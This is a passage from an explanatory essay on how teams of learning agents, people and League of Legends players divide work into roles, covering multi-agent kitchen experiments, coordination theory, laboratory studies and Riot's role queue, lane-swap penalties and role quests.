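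Fixed jobs can also waste time when the workload is uneven. If fetching takes 20 steps and serving 10, specialists finish a dish every 20 steps and the server is idle half the time. If both stations have room for two cooks, generalists finish a dish every 15 steps on average. Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Too Many Specialists*, using a simulated kitchen whose agents followed written rules and did not learn. Each agent had certain skills, and some agents refused tasks outside them. When all agents refused, the team completed significantly fewer meals, and specialists stood idle while others needed help. The loss was smaller if the specialists actively approached others and had clear preferences about joining or starting tasks, because they found suitable work sooner.

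Panny and colleagues also varied team size, which Mieczkowski and colleagues did not do in their kitchens. Larger teams made more onion soup, because several agents could work on its steps at once, though each additional agent helped less. Steak had to be made in a fixed sequence of steps, and easy communication drew in more helpers than the job could use. When communication was harder, the working groups stayed small and the steaks were made faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues' formula can be applied to any number of cooks, but it leaves out the effort of coordinating them, so it may be less accurate for a team of five or eleven than for a pair.

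### Roles that are easier to learn

Agents might specialise even where generalists would earn more, because a cook who only fetches onions has less to learn than one who makes the whole soup. In Experiment 3, Mieczkowski and colleagues kept the best strategy the same and enlarged the grid around it in seven stages. One version gave the cooks more floor to explore, while the other gave them more to observe by adding only squares they couldn't reach. The researchers trained ten pairs for each size, version and recipe.

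For three-onion soup, they report that the best strategy has a divergence of 0. Pairs in the smallest kitchen averaged a divergence of 0.31 and a reward of 13.7, while pairs in the largest kitchen with extra floor averaged 0.75 and 6.7. Over the seven sizes, divergence rose and reward fell, so the cooks became more specialised while doing worse. This is hard to explain if they specialised because it earned them more reward.

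For the simpler one-onion soup, divergence again rose as the kitchen got larger, from 0.75 to complete separation, but the reward hardly changed, going from 24.8 in the smallest kitchen to 24.3 in the largest. Dividing into roles seems to have worked about as well here as everyone doing everything.

The evidence is weaker for kitchens with unreachable squares. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that specialisation increased there too, but they report no significant trend for either recipe. With three-onion soup, average specialisation was 0.31 in the smallest kitchen and between 0.48 and 0.99 in the others, in no particular order. Some of these averages cover only five to seven pairs, because the agents in the other runs never learned to do anything useful. Rewards still fell from 13.7 to 6.5, so the additional observations made learning harder even when they did not consistently increase specialisation.

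In the first two experiments, Mieczkowski and colleagues kept only the best of five or ten runs. This removes some failures of learning, and is reasonable if the aim is to find out which strategy earns most. But if no run produces a good generalist strategy, the best one will still be a pair of specialists. Because of this selection, the main percentages also don't give the share of all training runs that ended in roles, although they report that the patterns looked similar across the random starts in Experiment 1.

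Learning difficulties also distort the heterogeneity gain. In multi-goal capture, the gain was larger when the worse goal set the reward than when the average did, although the allocation theory predicts the same gain for both. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared-network teams. These teams had many equally good strategies under the average rule, but under the worse-goal rule their only good strategy was to meet at the exact midpoint, which they seldom found. Part of the 0.21 gain therefore came from the shared-network teams' poor learning rather than from the value of roles.

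The distortion can also go the other way. When eight agents had to choose among eight tasks and earned a reward only if they all chose the same one, teams with separate networks scored 0.75 lower than teams with a shared network. In theory the difference should have been 0, since separate networks can also produce identical behaviour. The agents with separate networks needed longer to agree, and Amir and colleagues found that more training moved the difference towards 0.

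More training is thus one way to tell whether a role raises the team's score or is merely easier to learn. Another is to write a good generalist strategy by hand and compare its score with the trained specialists' score. If the generalists score higher, the specialists have learned a division of labour that the game doesn't reward.

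## How identical players settle who does what

Even when a game rewards a division of labour, it may not matter who does which job, as with the two cooks who could swap fetching and serving. Five identical players can fill five different jobs in $5!=120$ ways, all equally good. Each player can work out that the team should split the work, but not which job to take.

Suppose the five players can't talk, and each picks a job at random. There are $5^5=3125$ equally likely combinations, so the chance that they cover every job is

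$$\frac{5!}{5^5}=\frac{120}{3125}=0.0384,$$

or about 3.8 per cent. On average they cover 3.4 of the five jobs. Two players with two jobs succeed half the time, while ten outfield footballers choosing among ten positions would succeed about once in 2,750 attempts. A shared preference for some jobs makes success less likely. If every player picks job $j$ with probability $p_j$, the chance of covering all five is $5!\,p_1p_2p_3p_4p_5$, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Players who all use the same rule, choose only once and have nothing to tell them apart therefore can't beat 3.8 per cent.

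Repetition helps, but how much depends on what the players do after a partial success. If all five choose again at random after every failure, they need 26 rounds on average. If anyone who is alone in a job keeps it, and the others choose at random among the remaining jobs, the average falls to 3.5 rounds. This works only if the players see which jobs their teammates have taken and expect those teammates to keep them.

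### Using history as a precedent

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied the best way for players with identical preferences to coordinate over repeated rounds. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe and criticise Haller and Crawford's solution. In the game, players earn a point whenever their actions match, but they have no shared names for the actions, so they can't both follow a rule such as "take the first one". With two players and two actions, this is the same problem as dividing two jobs, because we can rename one player's actions so that "matching" means taking different jobs.

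In the two-action game, each cook tosses a coin every round until one fetches and the other serves, which takes two rounds on average. A round in which both fetch doesn't help, because it leaves them with identical histories. Once they have acted differently, their histories differ, and they can use who fetched last time as a precedent.

A failure can also create a precedent. Suppose two friends want to meet in one of three cafés but have no shared names for them. If they go to different cafés on the first day, they can both go to the third the next day and be certain to meet. Haller and Crawford also analyse games in which players sometimes choose an action that is worse in the short term, hoping to create a useful precedent.

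Goyal and Janssen object that players can continue a precedent in more than one way. After a round in which Ann fetched and Ben served, they could keep those jobs or trade them every round. Haller and Crawford allow either, since both earn the maximum. But if Ann keeps her job while Ben switches, both will fetch in the next round. A longer record doesn't remove this risk, because any finite record fits many rules for future rounds. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some earlier convention about how to continue a precedent, except in a few games, such as the one with three cafés, where only one continuation is best.

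The objection is directly relevant to whether players keep their jobs. If players can trade jobs without lowering their team's score, a player who does the same job for a whole match does so by convention.

Learning from experience does not fully remove the need for a convention. Goyal and Janssen discuss a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who showed that players who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability eventually predict each other correctly. The result holds only if no player starts by ruling out what the partner will actually do. Suppose Ann rules out from the start that Ben will serve for ever, and thinks before every round that he will probably switch. Ben can then serve a hundred times in a row and she will still expect him to switch. People who expect their partners to carry on as before learn much faster, but that expectation is already a kind of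 convention.

People don't always find the best strategy, even when there is only one. The laboratory study *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters kept the task simple and limited what the players could see. Complexity and irrelevant information both hindered learning. A precedent is also of little use to a player who wasn't there when it was set, which is one reason partners who never trained together often struggle.

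### Focal points and stubborn players

Players may not need a history if one solution stands out. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. Two people who lose each other in a supermarket can meet without having agreed on a place if both think of the same obvious spot. *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021) points out that this fails if they think of several such spots.

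A focal point for dividing jobs has to distinguish between the players. Two people trying to meet can both go to the same obvious place, but two cooks have to do different things. The rule "whoever starts nearer the onions fetches" works because it refers to a difference between the cooks. The idea that fetching is the more important job doesn't help, because both cooks would then fetch. Shirt numbers or starting positions can work equally well, even if they have nothing to do with ability.

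Another solution is for one player to stay put while the other adapts. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone call this the most efficient way to coordinate over repeated rounds, but note that the players must still settle who stays put. Suppose both cooks have chosen to fetch, and each then stays with probability $s$ and otherwise switches. They separate if exactly one of them switches, which has probability $2s(1-s)$. This is at most 1/2, so identical cooks do no better than if each tossed a fair coin. Cooks who already differ in stubbornness can do better, and they separate at once if one always stays and the other always switches.

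Fixed jobs can be unfair when the players want the same one. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* considers two players who compete for a resource that only one can use at a time. If the same player always gets it, the outcome is efficient but unfair. Choosing at random is fair, but inefficient because the players sometimes collide and sometimes both hold back. With a signal that both can see, such as a clock, they can take turns without talking. One uses the resource in even minutes and the other in odd minutes, although they still have to settle who gets which.

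### When small differences raise the score

Players might also reach different jobs gradually, by drifting apart. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, examine when such drift helps a team with a shared reward. In their example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If the taxis choose work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

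$$U(p,q)=1+p(1-q)+q(1-p)=1+p+q-2pq$$

If both taxis must use the same probability, they do best at 1/2, which earns 1.5. Neither can improve on this alone, because when $q=1/2$ the reward is 1.5 whatever $p$ is. To see what they can do together, write $p=\tfrac12+a$ and $q=\tfrac12+b$. The formula then becomes

$$U=1.5-2ab$$

so any two changes in opposite directions raise the reward, however small they are. Each taxi's drift then makes its partner's more worthwhile, as with the two cooks in self-play, until the taxis separate completely and earn 2.

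A general theorem explains why neither taxi could improve the result alone. Emmons and colleagues consider games in which interchangeable players share a reward and all use the same strategy. They call that strategy a local optimum if the players can't raise the reward by all making the same small change to it. They prove that every such local optimum is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, even if the change is large.

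The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of $n$ players could switch to a certain action and raise the team's reward by $g$. Now let every player switch to that action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one player switches is about $n\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more do is of order $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the expected gain of about $n\varepsilon g$ outweighs any damage from several players switching at once. This small change to the players' shared strategy raises the reward, so the original strategy wasn't a local optimum.

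If a team that trains with one common network has reached a symmetric optimum, the theorem implies that training a single agent further can't improve the score. Improving it requires changing at least two agents. This assumes that agents can shift a little probability to any single action. Some learned policies can't do this, such as those that draw a steering angle from a bell curve.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, small, unequal changes by several players can improve on a symmetric local optimum if and only if at least one player is randomising. The taxis at 1/2 meet this condition. The degenerate games include those in which the players' random choices make no difference to the reward.

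Even when everyone acts predictably, changing several players' actions at once may still help. Suppose ten robots each choose action $a$, $b$ or $c$. The team earns 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more ($1+\varepsilon$) if one chooses $b$ and nine choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. If identical robots tried to reach the better arrangement by chance, their best plan would be for each to choose $b$ with probability 0.1 and $c$ otherwise. Exactly one robot would then choose $b$ with probability $0.9^9\approx 0.39$, so the team would usually earn nothing. The robots do better if they all choose $a$ and give up the extra $\varepsilon$. A designer who could tell one robot to choose $b$ and the rest to choose $c$ would get the higher reward every time.

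Emmons and colleagues also looked for the best symmetric strategies in computer-generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on their size, had a best symmetric strategy that involved randomising. Small differences between players would therefore raise the reward in these games. In games built so that the highest payoffs came from everyone doing the same thing, no best symmetric strategy involved randomising. The percentages are weak evidence about commercial team games, whose designers don't draw the payoffs at random.

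### Splitting a grid without talking

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone tested how people divide a task that can be split in several obvious ways. They put 90 students into 45 random pairs, told them not to talk, and had each pair play 60 rounds on an 8×8 grid of tiles. In about half the rounds, the computer hid a unicorn under one tile. Both players uncovered tiles at the same time and guessed whether there was a unicorn. Each saw only what was under the tiles they uncovered themselves, but any tile that both had uncovered changed colour for both. They could also see each other's guesses.

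A correct guess earned 32 points and a wrong one cost 64. Each player also lost a point for every tile that both had uncovered. In a round without a unicorn, two players who each searched the whole grid would guess correctly but score −32. If they searched different halves and trusted each other's guesses, both would score 32. The researchers measured the division of labour as

$$\frac{(\text{tiles that at least one player uncovered})-(\text{tiles that both uncovered})}{64}$$

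which is 1 when a pair covers the whole grid without overlap. They used only rounds without a unicorn, since players who found it could stop searching.

Of the 45 pairs, 26 found a stable split. There are $2^{64}$ ways to divide the tiles between two players, but the stable, successful splits were of only four kinds. Some pairs divided the grid into left and right, some into top and bottom, and some into inside and outside. In others, one player searched everything and the partner searched nothing, and both received full marks. One pair had a high average of 0.82 without any recognisable stable split.

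The players didn't start with these splits, even though they seem obvious. The measure averaged 0.36 in the first round and 0.74 by round 60. No player searched exactly one half of the grid before round 4, no pair settled on a stable split before round 11, and most successful pairs settled around round 20. Two players choosing between two known jobs by coin toss would need only two rounds on average to end up in different jobs, but these players also had to discover what the jobs were.

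Players tended to repeat searches that scored well. After a score of 29 or more, they searched nearly the same tiles again 79 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent after lower scores. When two players' searches overlapped heavily, they divided the grid best in the next round if one kept to the same tiles and the other moved.

Players were more likely to keep searching the same tiles if these already resembled one side of an obvious split, so who kept their tiles seems to have depended partly on chance. In one pair, the overlapping tiles in round 23 looked like the right half of the grid. The player who had been searching that half stayed there, and the partner searched the entire left half in the next round.

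Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone compared three models of these choices. In the simplest, players had fixed preferences for certain regions, and simulated pairs failed to learn a good split. A more complex model added the tendency to repeat successful searches. In the most complex, players were also drawn towards obvious regions that resembled their own search or complemented the overlap. This model fitted the students' choices best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the students spent more time in partly divided states than the models predicted.

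Most successful pairs kept their sides instead of trading them. They seem to have shared the convention that Goyal and Janssen think players need, perhaps because repeating a search is easier than remembering to swap. In rounds with an almost perfect division, about 12 per cent of searches still included some misplaced tiles, but players often returned to their full region in the next round. Nineteen pairs had no stable split, so 60 rounds of practice may not be enough, even for two people with a simple task.

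### Guessing a number together

Players in the unicorn game had to find different regions, while those in Group Binary Search had to settle who would respond to an error. Roberts and Goldstone (2011) introduced this second game in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*. The computer chose a target between 51 and 100, and each group member entered a number between 0 and 50. If the numbers didn't add up to the target, everyone received the same feedback and tried again. The feedback alternated from game to game between giving the size of the error, such as "too low by 17", and giving only its direction. Each game ended when the group hit the target or after 15 rounds.

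A group that is 10 too low can correct the error in many ways, but its members can easily overcorrect. If each of 17 people adds 10, the group overshoots by 160. When members know the size of the error, they could each correct an equal share of it, with some random rounding if it doesn't divide evenly, but few did. In rounds where the error divided evenly, about 15 per cent of members in small groups made the equal correction, and nobody in large groups did.

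The 18 groups contained 106 students and played ten games each without talking. Roberts and Goldstone counted groups of two or three as small and groups of ten or more as large. Larger groups took longer, as the average numbers of rounds show:

| Group size | Feedback gives the size of the error | Feedback gives only the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Small (2–3) | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium (4–7) | 8.7 | 9.8 |
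| Large (10–17) | 11.1 | 12.0 |

To look for roles, the researchers measured how much each member changed their number in the direction the feedback indicated. In large groups, members reacted more consistently as the rounds went by, and the differences between members tended to grow from game to game. Some kept adjusting their numbers while others hardly changed theirs. Groups with greater differences between members also solved their games faster. In small groups, members grew more alike over the ten games, and the differences between them didn't predict speed.

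Many members of large groups said afterwards that they had stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to react. Stopping is a useful role in a large group because the others have fewer people's changes to predict, but if everyone stops, the group never reaches the target. In every large group, at least one person deliberately moved the wrong way to offset an expected overreaction, which slowed the group down.

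The evidence for these roles is thin. There were only four large groups, with 10, 16, 17 and 17 members. The link between differences and speed has a reported p-value of 0.012, but that figure matches a calculation that treats the groups' 40 games as independent. Games by the same group aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. The evidence that differences grew was weaker still, with a p-value of 0.068, and reached the usual threshold of 0.05 only in games where members knew the size of the error. Roberts and Goldstone call the findings preliminary.

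In the best model from their computer simulations, every agent followed the same rule. It drew a random step size, kept moving by that amount, and took smaller steps whenever the feedback changed direction. With only directional feedback, groups of these agents needed 10.3 rounds on average, close to the students' 10.5. This is another reason for caution, because random differences within a game may be enough to explain the overall speed, without members keeping a role from one game to the next. Researchers have since given the same game to language models.

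Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues argue in their 2024 review, *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, that roles arise when each member tries to complement what they expect the others to do. In *Doing Your Own Thing, Together* (2025), Goldstone describes successful players as consistent in their own behaviour and different from one another. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that people divide work by inferring what their partners intend, and point to simulated cooks that needed such inferences to share out the steps of a recipe. Roberts and Goldstone's results fit this account, but members who stop reacting near the target need only a rough guess that someone else will continue.

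### When assigned roles get in the way

Assigning roles at the start, instead of leaving players to settle them, didn't help in an experiment by Curioni, Vesper and colleagues (2019), in *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*. Two people sat on opposite sides of a glass panel and traced squares on it with their fingers. The panel showed two overlapping squares, one turned by 45 degrees, and the partners tried to reach the points where the outlines crossed at the same moment. In easier trials both traced the same square, while in harder trials they traced different ones, so one person was slowing down for a corner while the other was on a straight line.

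Ten pairs did the task without assigned roles, and another ten had a leader who set the pace and a follower who adjusted to it. All the players could see their partners' movements. In the easier trials, the two groups coordinated about equally well, with partners reaching the crossing points 80 milliseconds apart without roles and 70 with them. In the harder trials, the gap was 210 milliseconds without roles and 280 with them. Without roles, both partners slowed down on the straight lines and cut corners to stay together. With roles, only the followers cut corners, and they didn't adjust their speed enough.

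In a third version, the leader sat behind a one-way mirror and couldn't see the follower. The gap in the harder trials fell to 220 milliseconds, close to the result without roles. Curioni and colleagues suggest that seeing the follower had made leaders less predictable, and that followers had expected help from leaders who could see them. The evidence that the mirror pairs did as well as pairs without roles is weak, since the data were only about 2.5 times more likely if the two groups performed equally than if they differed. The instructions also differed, since both partners were responsible for meeting at the crossing points when there were no roles, but only the follower was when there were.

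Curioni and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which roles did help. In one, two people had to move objects back and forth along crossing paths without colliding. Nearly all pairs settled on one person moving in a straight line and the other curving around. In another, pairs improvised matching movements. Experts did better without a leader, but novices did better with one.

The tracing result applies most directly to moments in games when two players must time their movements precisely, such as a pass to a running teammate. If only one player is responsible for adjusting, the pair may lose the benefit of the other's corrections. The result gives no reason to expect a football team to do better without an assigned goalkeeper. The roles in the tracing task determined who should adapt, but both partners had to trace a square whoever led. A football team also has to divide the work,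 and it can concede if its goal is empty while the players work out who should guard it.

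## League of Legends: how a player habit became a rule

League of Legends regularly puts five strangers on a team and gives them a short time to divide up the jobs. When Riot Games released it in 2009, the rules didn't assign anyone a position on the map. Players developed five standard positions themselves. Riot later wrote these into the game, first by labeling each player with a position before the match and then by rewarding players for playing that position.

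### Five players and four sources of income

The map is a square with the two teams' bases in opposite corners. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. One follows the left and top edges, one crosses the middle, and one follows the bottom and right edges. Towers called turrets guard each lane. A team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. About every half-minute, each base sends a group of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called minions, down every lane. The land between the lanes, called the jungle, contains monsters that fight only players who attack them.

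Before the match starts, each player picks a champion to control, a character with its own abilities. Champions begin weak. They gain experience when minions die nearby, and they earn gold mainly by landing the killing blow on minions and monsters. Experience improves a champion's abilities, and gold buys equipment.

In the standard arrangement, one player goes to the top lane, one to the middle, one to the jungle and two to the bottom. *I Predict a Riot* (Donaldson, 2017) describes what each does. The top player usually picks a champion that is hard to kill, and the middle player picks a mage or assassin who can quickly reach the rest of the map. The jungler roams between the lanes and joins fights where an opponent is vulnerable. One of the bottom players, often called the carry, picks a fragile champion that needs time and expensive equipment to become powerful. The other, the support,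 protects the carry.

Gold explains much of this arrangement. The game has "only four sources of income", the three lanes and the jungle, the Riot designer Jeffrey Lin says in Riot Games' *New champion select roundtable* (2015). Suppose each source yields one unit of gold a minute and a single player can collect all of it. Five players who all go to the middle share one unit, while a team that covers every source collects four. A fifth player can't raise the total, so it makes sense to give this player a job that needs little gold. Leaving the bottom lane's gold to the carry also helps the team if one finished piece of equipment is worth more than two half-finished ones. This is the same kind of convexity that made roles profitable in Amir and colleagues' theory.

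The four sources don't determine which lane should get two players, or what the support should do apart from leaving the gold to someone else. The usual explanation for choosing the bottom lane is that it is closer to the dragon, a strong monster that benefits the whole team that kills it. Before 2016, the rules rewarded a team for covering all four sources but didn't force any of the five positions. Players decided the rest by following what others did.

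Players call the standard arrangement the meta, short for metagame. According to Donaldson, the positions have hardly changed since players first adopted them, although updates have moved individual champions from one position to another. *Metagaming and Subversive Play in League of Legends* describes interviews from an earlier project, in which Donaldson spoke to thirteen high-level players on the Korean and Oceanic servers at the end of the 2015 season. Some complained that updates had weakened their usual combination of position and champion type. They had either switched to another standard combination or kept the old one and enjoyed the game less. None of these players had considered leaving the standard positions, although Riot allowed it at the time.

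Only one of the thirteen had done so, and he reached the second-highest ranked tier. Players could therefore win at a high level without the standard positions, but his alternatives weren't necessarily better. Part of his advantage came from facing opponents who had never practised against them, and he would lose that part if many players copied him.

### What match records show

Two studies from the same period looked for roles in large numbers of matches. Ong, Deolalikar and Peng (2015), in *Player Behavior and Optimal Team Composition for Online Multiplayer Games*, used a program to group players by how they behaved, without specifying the roles in advance. The groups largely matched styles of play that experts could recognise and name, though some surprised the experts. The researchers could also predict the winner fairly accurately from each team's mix of styles. This is good evidence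 that League of Legends had a role structure, but weaker evidence about where that structure came from, because a champion built to heal will produce a healer's record whoever controls it.

*The Proficiency-Congruency Dilemma* (Kim, Keegan and colleagues, 2015) examined the choice players faced before every match between the champion they played best and one that filled a gap in the team. Using data on 3.36 million players, the study found that players' experience with their champions improved a team's results more than a good fit between the champions did. But it compared only teams that players had actually formed, and most players already followed the standard positions. The finding doesn't show that a team could do without a jungler so that everyone could play a favourite top-lane champion.

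### Labels for strangers

In ranked matches, most players joined alone or with one friend, so they had three or four strangers on their team. They claimed positions by typing in a chat window. According to Kotaku Australia, calling a position first often failed to settle who got it. Lin says most conflicts were over the middle lane or the jungle. A player who left at this stage broke up the team and could receive a penalty. Riot had tried Team Builder, in which players chose their champion before they met their teammates, but few people used it.

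In early 2016 Riot introduced a new queue in which players chose two of the five positions before the system looked for teammates, or chose "fill" if they were willing to play any position. Kotaku quotes Riot's promise that everyone would get one of their two choices, with the first choice more likely. Riot settled on two because ranked players used 2.2 positions on average, according to a Riot designer quoted by Ten Ton Hammer. But the system later began giving some players positions they hadn't chosen, and by 2026 Riot was trying to make this "auto-filling" less unpleasant.

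Riot's designers once avoided anything that "enforced the meta" because they wanted players to be free to choose any position. In the roundtable, Lin explains that they changed their minds because the income sources already fix the positions, so a team's variety has to come from its champions. His colleague Eric Kenna adds that players who wanted to try something very unusual did so in groups of five friends anyway. Lin's argument is convincing for the four positions that collect income, but it doesn't cover the support, which exists because a team has more players than income sources. Even so, the new queue made support an official position like the others.

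The queue gave each player a position before the match, so players no longer had to argue over positions. But the software didn't make anyone play their position once the match began. A player who had queued as support could go into the jungle and stay there, and teammates could complain but not stop them.

### The support who left the bottom lane

In November 2016, a North American player named AdellaideSkyhart asked Riot why it kept suspending the account. The player specialised in Singed, a sturdy champion whose trail of poison hurts opponents who chase him. Most people play Singed in the top lane, but AdellaideSkyhart queued as support, left the carry alone in the bottom lane, and ran through enemy territory to steal resources and disrupt the opponents' plans.

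Riot's representative replied that staff had reviewed the account by hand and suspended it for two weeks, and that another such finding would lead to a permanent ban. The representative explained that choosing Singed as a support wasn't an offence in itself but refusing to work with teammates was, and recommended using the strategy only with friends who didn't mind it.

Another player posted the exchange on Reddit, where it drew almost 8,000 comments. Donaldson analyses selected posts from three discussions of the case. Much of the argument concerned Riot's written rules, which supported both sides. Riot listed "not sticking to the metagame" and tactical disagreements among the things players should not report. But it also made ignoring "the team aspect of the game" an offence, and told players in its code of conduct to support their team.

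The player's defenders pointed out that AdellaideSkyhart was trying to win and, according to one of them, had a decent record. No rule defined what a support had to do. They asked how anyone would discover new strategies if Riot punished every experiment. They also saw a double standard, because nobody was banned for playing a popular champion badly. Donaldson's figures lend this objection some support, because a champion's success had little effect on its popularity in one middling division. Ezreal, one of the ten most played champions there, had the 17th-worst results of all 134. Some defenders mentioned a professional team that had used Miss Fortune, normally a carry, as a support at the world championship. That comparison is weaker, because the team chose her as a surprise answer to one opponent.

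The critics distinguished an unusual champion from an unusual job. One wrote that any champion was acceptable as a support, but that AdellaideSkyhart wasn't supporting anyone. This critic argued that a player who chooses a queue with assigned positions agrees to do the job that comes with the position. Another objected that a player who breaks the meta alone makes four strangers take part in the experiment. The carry has to face two opponents without help, and the other three then have to adapt to a weaker carry.

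Donaldson classifies the strategy as "greed play", a term for behaviour that benefits only the person doing it but isn't meant to disrupt others. The term doesn't fit very well, since teammates share any victory. The critics' point about consent seems stronger. Riot advised playing this way with friends, which implies that the strategy was acceptable if teammates expected it. The support's duty to stay with the carry was therefore a convention in the sense used earlier. The queue had strengthened that convention by giving every carry a teammate labelled "support", and Riot's staff then punished someone for not doing what a support was expected to do.

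The case doesn't show how strictly Riot enforced the convention in general. In its message, Riot also accused the player of failing to communicate but gave no examples, so the strategy may not have been the only reason for the suspension. But Donaldson mentions another successful player whom Riot penalised in February 2017 for many of the same reasons.

### When professionals swapped lanes

Professional teammates train together and agree on a plan, so consent isn't a problem for them. This allowed many teams to use lane swaps. At the start of a match, the carry and support went to the top lane, where they faced a single opponent, instead of meeting the opposing pair in the bottom lane. The players kept their usual jobs but did them in different lanes.

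*LoL patch 25.05 to make early game lane swapping 'non-viable'* (Sacco, 2025) quotes Riot's notes for its patch of 5 March 2025. In them, Riot argued that the uneven lanes created by swaps made some champions nearly unplayable and deprived viewers of more exciting contests. It added that even professionals didn't particularly enjoy them. Riot had already tried to discourage swaps by making the first turrets in the top and middle lanes tougher early in the match, but teams still gained too much from skipping the normal opening.

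The new rule applied when two players who weren't junglers spent time together in the top or middle lane between 1:30 and 3:30 on the match clock. After a warning, the offending players earned half the usual gold and experience from minions. This penalty continued for 20 seconds after an offence in the top lane and 6 seconds after one in the middle. The defending turret took 95 per cent less damage and destroyed minions much faster, while the nearest defender received the gold and experience for those minions. In the top lane, the turret also did ten times its normal damage to champions, and the defender took half the usual damage while under it.

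The rule made exceptions for teams without a jungler, which put two players in the top lane, one in the middle and two at the bottom. Riot said such teams appeared in under 1 per cent of games. Their rarity suggests that players value the jungle's income, though habit probably contributes too, since the queue gives every team a jungler.

In a reaction Sacco includes, Ruddy Regan called the rule lazy and argued that players' natural progress towards a "solved" game was part of the game's beauty. Swaps were common among the teams with the most practice and the most to gain from winning, which suggests that the usual lanes were often not their best strategy. Riot was therefore protecting an arrangement it preferred for other reasons, including how matches looked to spectators.

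The rule could also penalise ordinary players who wandered into the wrong lane. Two weeks later, Riot reduced the loss of gold and experience from 50 to 25 per cent and shortened the detection period from 120 seconds to 85 in the top lane and 40 in the middle (Cabreros, 2025, *Patch 25.06 Notes*). Riot had designed the original rule to remove swaps from First Stand, an international tournament that month, while affecting everyday matches as little as possible. It hoped the milder version would suit both professional and everyday play.

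### Rewards for staying in position

In January 2026 Riot replaced the detection rule with a broader system that gave every position a *role quest*, a task that a player completes by doing the position's usual work and that brings a lasting benefit. Previously, only junglers and supports had similar quests, which were attached to items they bought. The game now assigned each player the quest for the position they held before the match, and two players who wanted to trade positions had to do so officially while choosing champions.

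Cabreros and House (2026), in *Patch 26.1 Notes*, give the details:

| Position | How the player completes the quest | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Kill minions, destroy turrets, help kill champions and large monsters, spend time in the lane | 600 experience, 12.5 per cent more experience from then on, a higher maximum level, and a free or improved teleport spell |
| Middle | The same, plus damage to opposing champions | Better boots and a faster return to base every five minutes |
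| Bottom (carry) | The same as top, with more points for minions | 300 gold, extra gold for later kills, and room for another item |
| Jungle | Kill monsters | More gold and experience from large monsters, and faster movement in the jungle |
| Support | Use the special support item | More gold over time, cheaper wards (devices that reveal part of the map), and a separate place to carry them |

Progress on the three new quests depends heavily on where the player is. A top player needs 1,200 points. They automatically earn 8 points every five seconds in and around the top lane, but only 1 point every three seconds elsewhere. Each minion they kill adds 2 points in the lane and 1 outside it. A player who kills seven minions a minute and earns no other points would get $96+14=110$ points a minute in the top lane and finish the quest in about 11 minutes. Anywhere else, the same player would get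 $20+7=27$ points a minute and need about 44 minutes, which is longer than most matches last.

Players other than the jungler also earn 25 per cent less gold and experience from minions outside their assigned lane until they reach level 3. A carry who swaps to the top lane therefore loses the same percentage early on as under the relaxed detection rule. But the new penalty applies even to a player alone in the wrong lane, and the swap also delays the player's quest.

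Riot introduced the quests mainly to even out the influence of the roles, rather than to prevent lane swaps. Riot Games' */dev*, a preview of the 2026 changes, describes the jungler and support as much more influential than the others, and the top and bottom players as the weakest. To correct this, Riot gave the top and bottom players the strongest new rewards. It also said it could remove the detection rule because players would progress faster in their assigned lane. Riot wrote this before the new season began, so it was predicting how professionals would respond.

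The software still doesn't force anyone to stay in a lane. A support can leave the carry, and a team can swap lanes if it accepts the disadvantage. But the positions have become designed roles that depend less on players' expectations, because the rules now reward players for keeping to them. In 2015, a top player could trade places with the carry without losing anything under the rules for having the wrong label. From 2026, the same trade put them at a disadvantage unless the two also exchanged labels before the match, even if all five players agreed to it.

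Much of this pressure ends once a player completes the quest. A carry then receives extra gold for minions in any lane, and a top player gains experience faster anywhere on the map. Cabreros and House say the aim is to reward playing in the assigned lane "at least for the first few minutes". Later, players must decide for themselves where they are most useful. Riot left the new quests out of Swiftplay, a shorter version of the game, and its rotating special modes, which kept the older rules for junglers and supports.

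### Adjustments after January 2026

The quests immediately affected which champions suited which position. The day after the new season started, Riot weakened Kayle, who had become very strong because of the top lane's extra experience. It also strengthened Quinn, who often leaves the top lane to roam, because the quests and other changes had hurt her.

Two weeks into the season, Cabreros and House (2026) wrote in *Patch 26.2 Notes* that each role felt "a lot more individualized and distinct". Top-lane players had higher levels, for instance, and carries had more items. This was the developers' impression, and they gave no measure of how differently players in the five positions behaved. They thought it was too early to say which role was strongest. They made only small changes to the support's quest, so that players could use the same key for their wards throughout the match. Their review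 of the season's changes did not discuss lane swaps.

The same patch shows how Riot separates positions from the champions who fill them. Malphite, usually a top-lane champion, had become popular as a jungler. Riot was pleased and wanted to keep him usable in both positions, but weakened him because he was winning too often. It treated Jayce, who had also moved into the jungle, similarly. Lin had described this kind of variety in 2015, with new champions in familiar positions.

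Riot now plans to loosen the link between champion and position further. In January 2027 it will adjust some of the quests so that players can use champions in several positions and in more varied teams, according to a Korean news report (황, 2026, *모든 소환사 티어 ‘아이언’된다... 라이엇, LoL 2027 시즌 첫 업데이트 공개*). Riot didn't say in the announcement which quests would change. A larger overhaul of the game is due later in 2027.

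## Fixed classes, role queues and games where every player is the same

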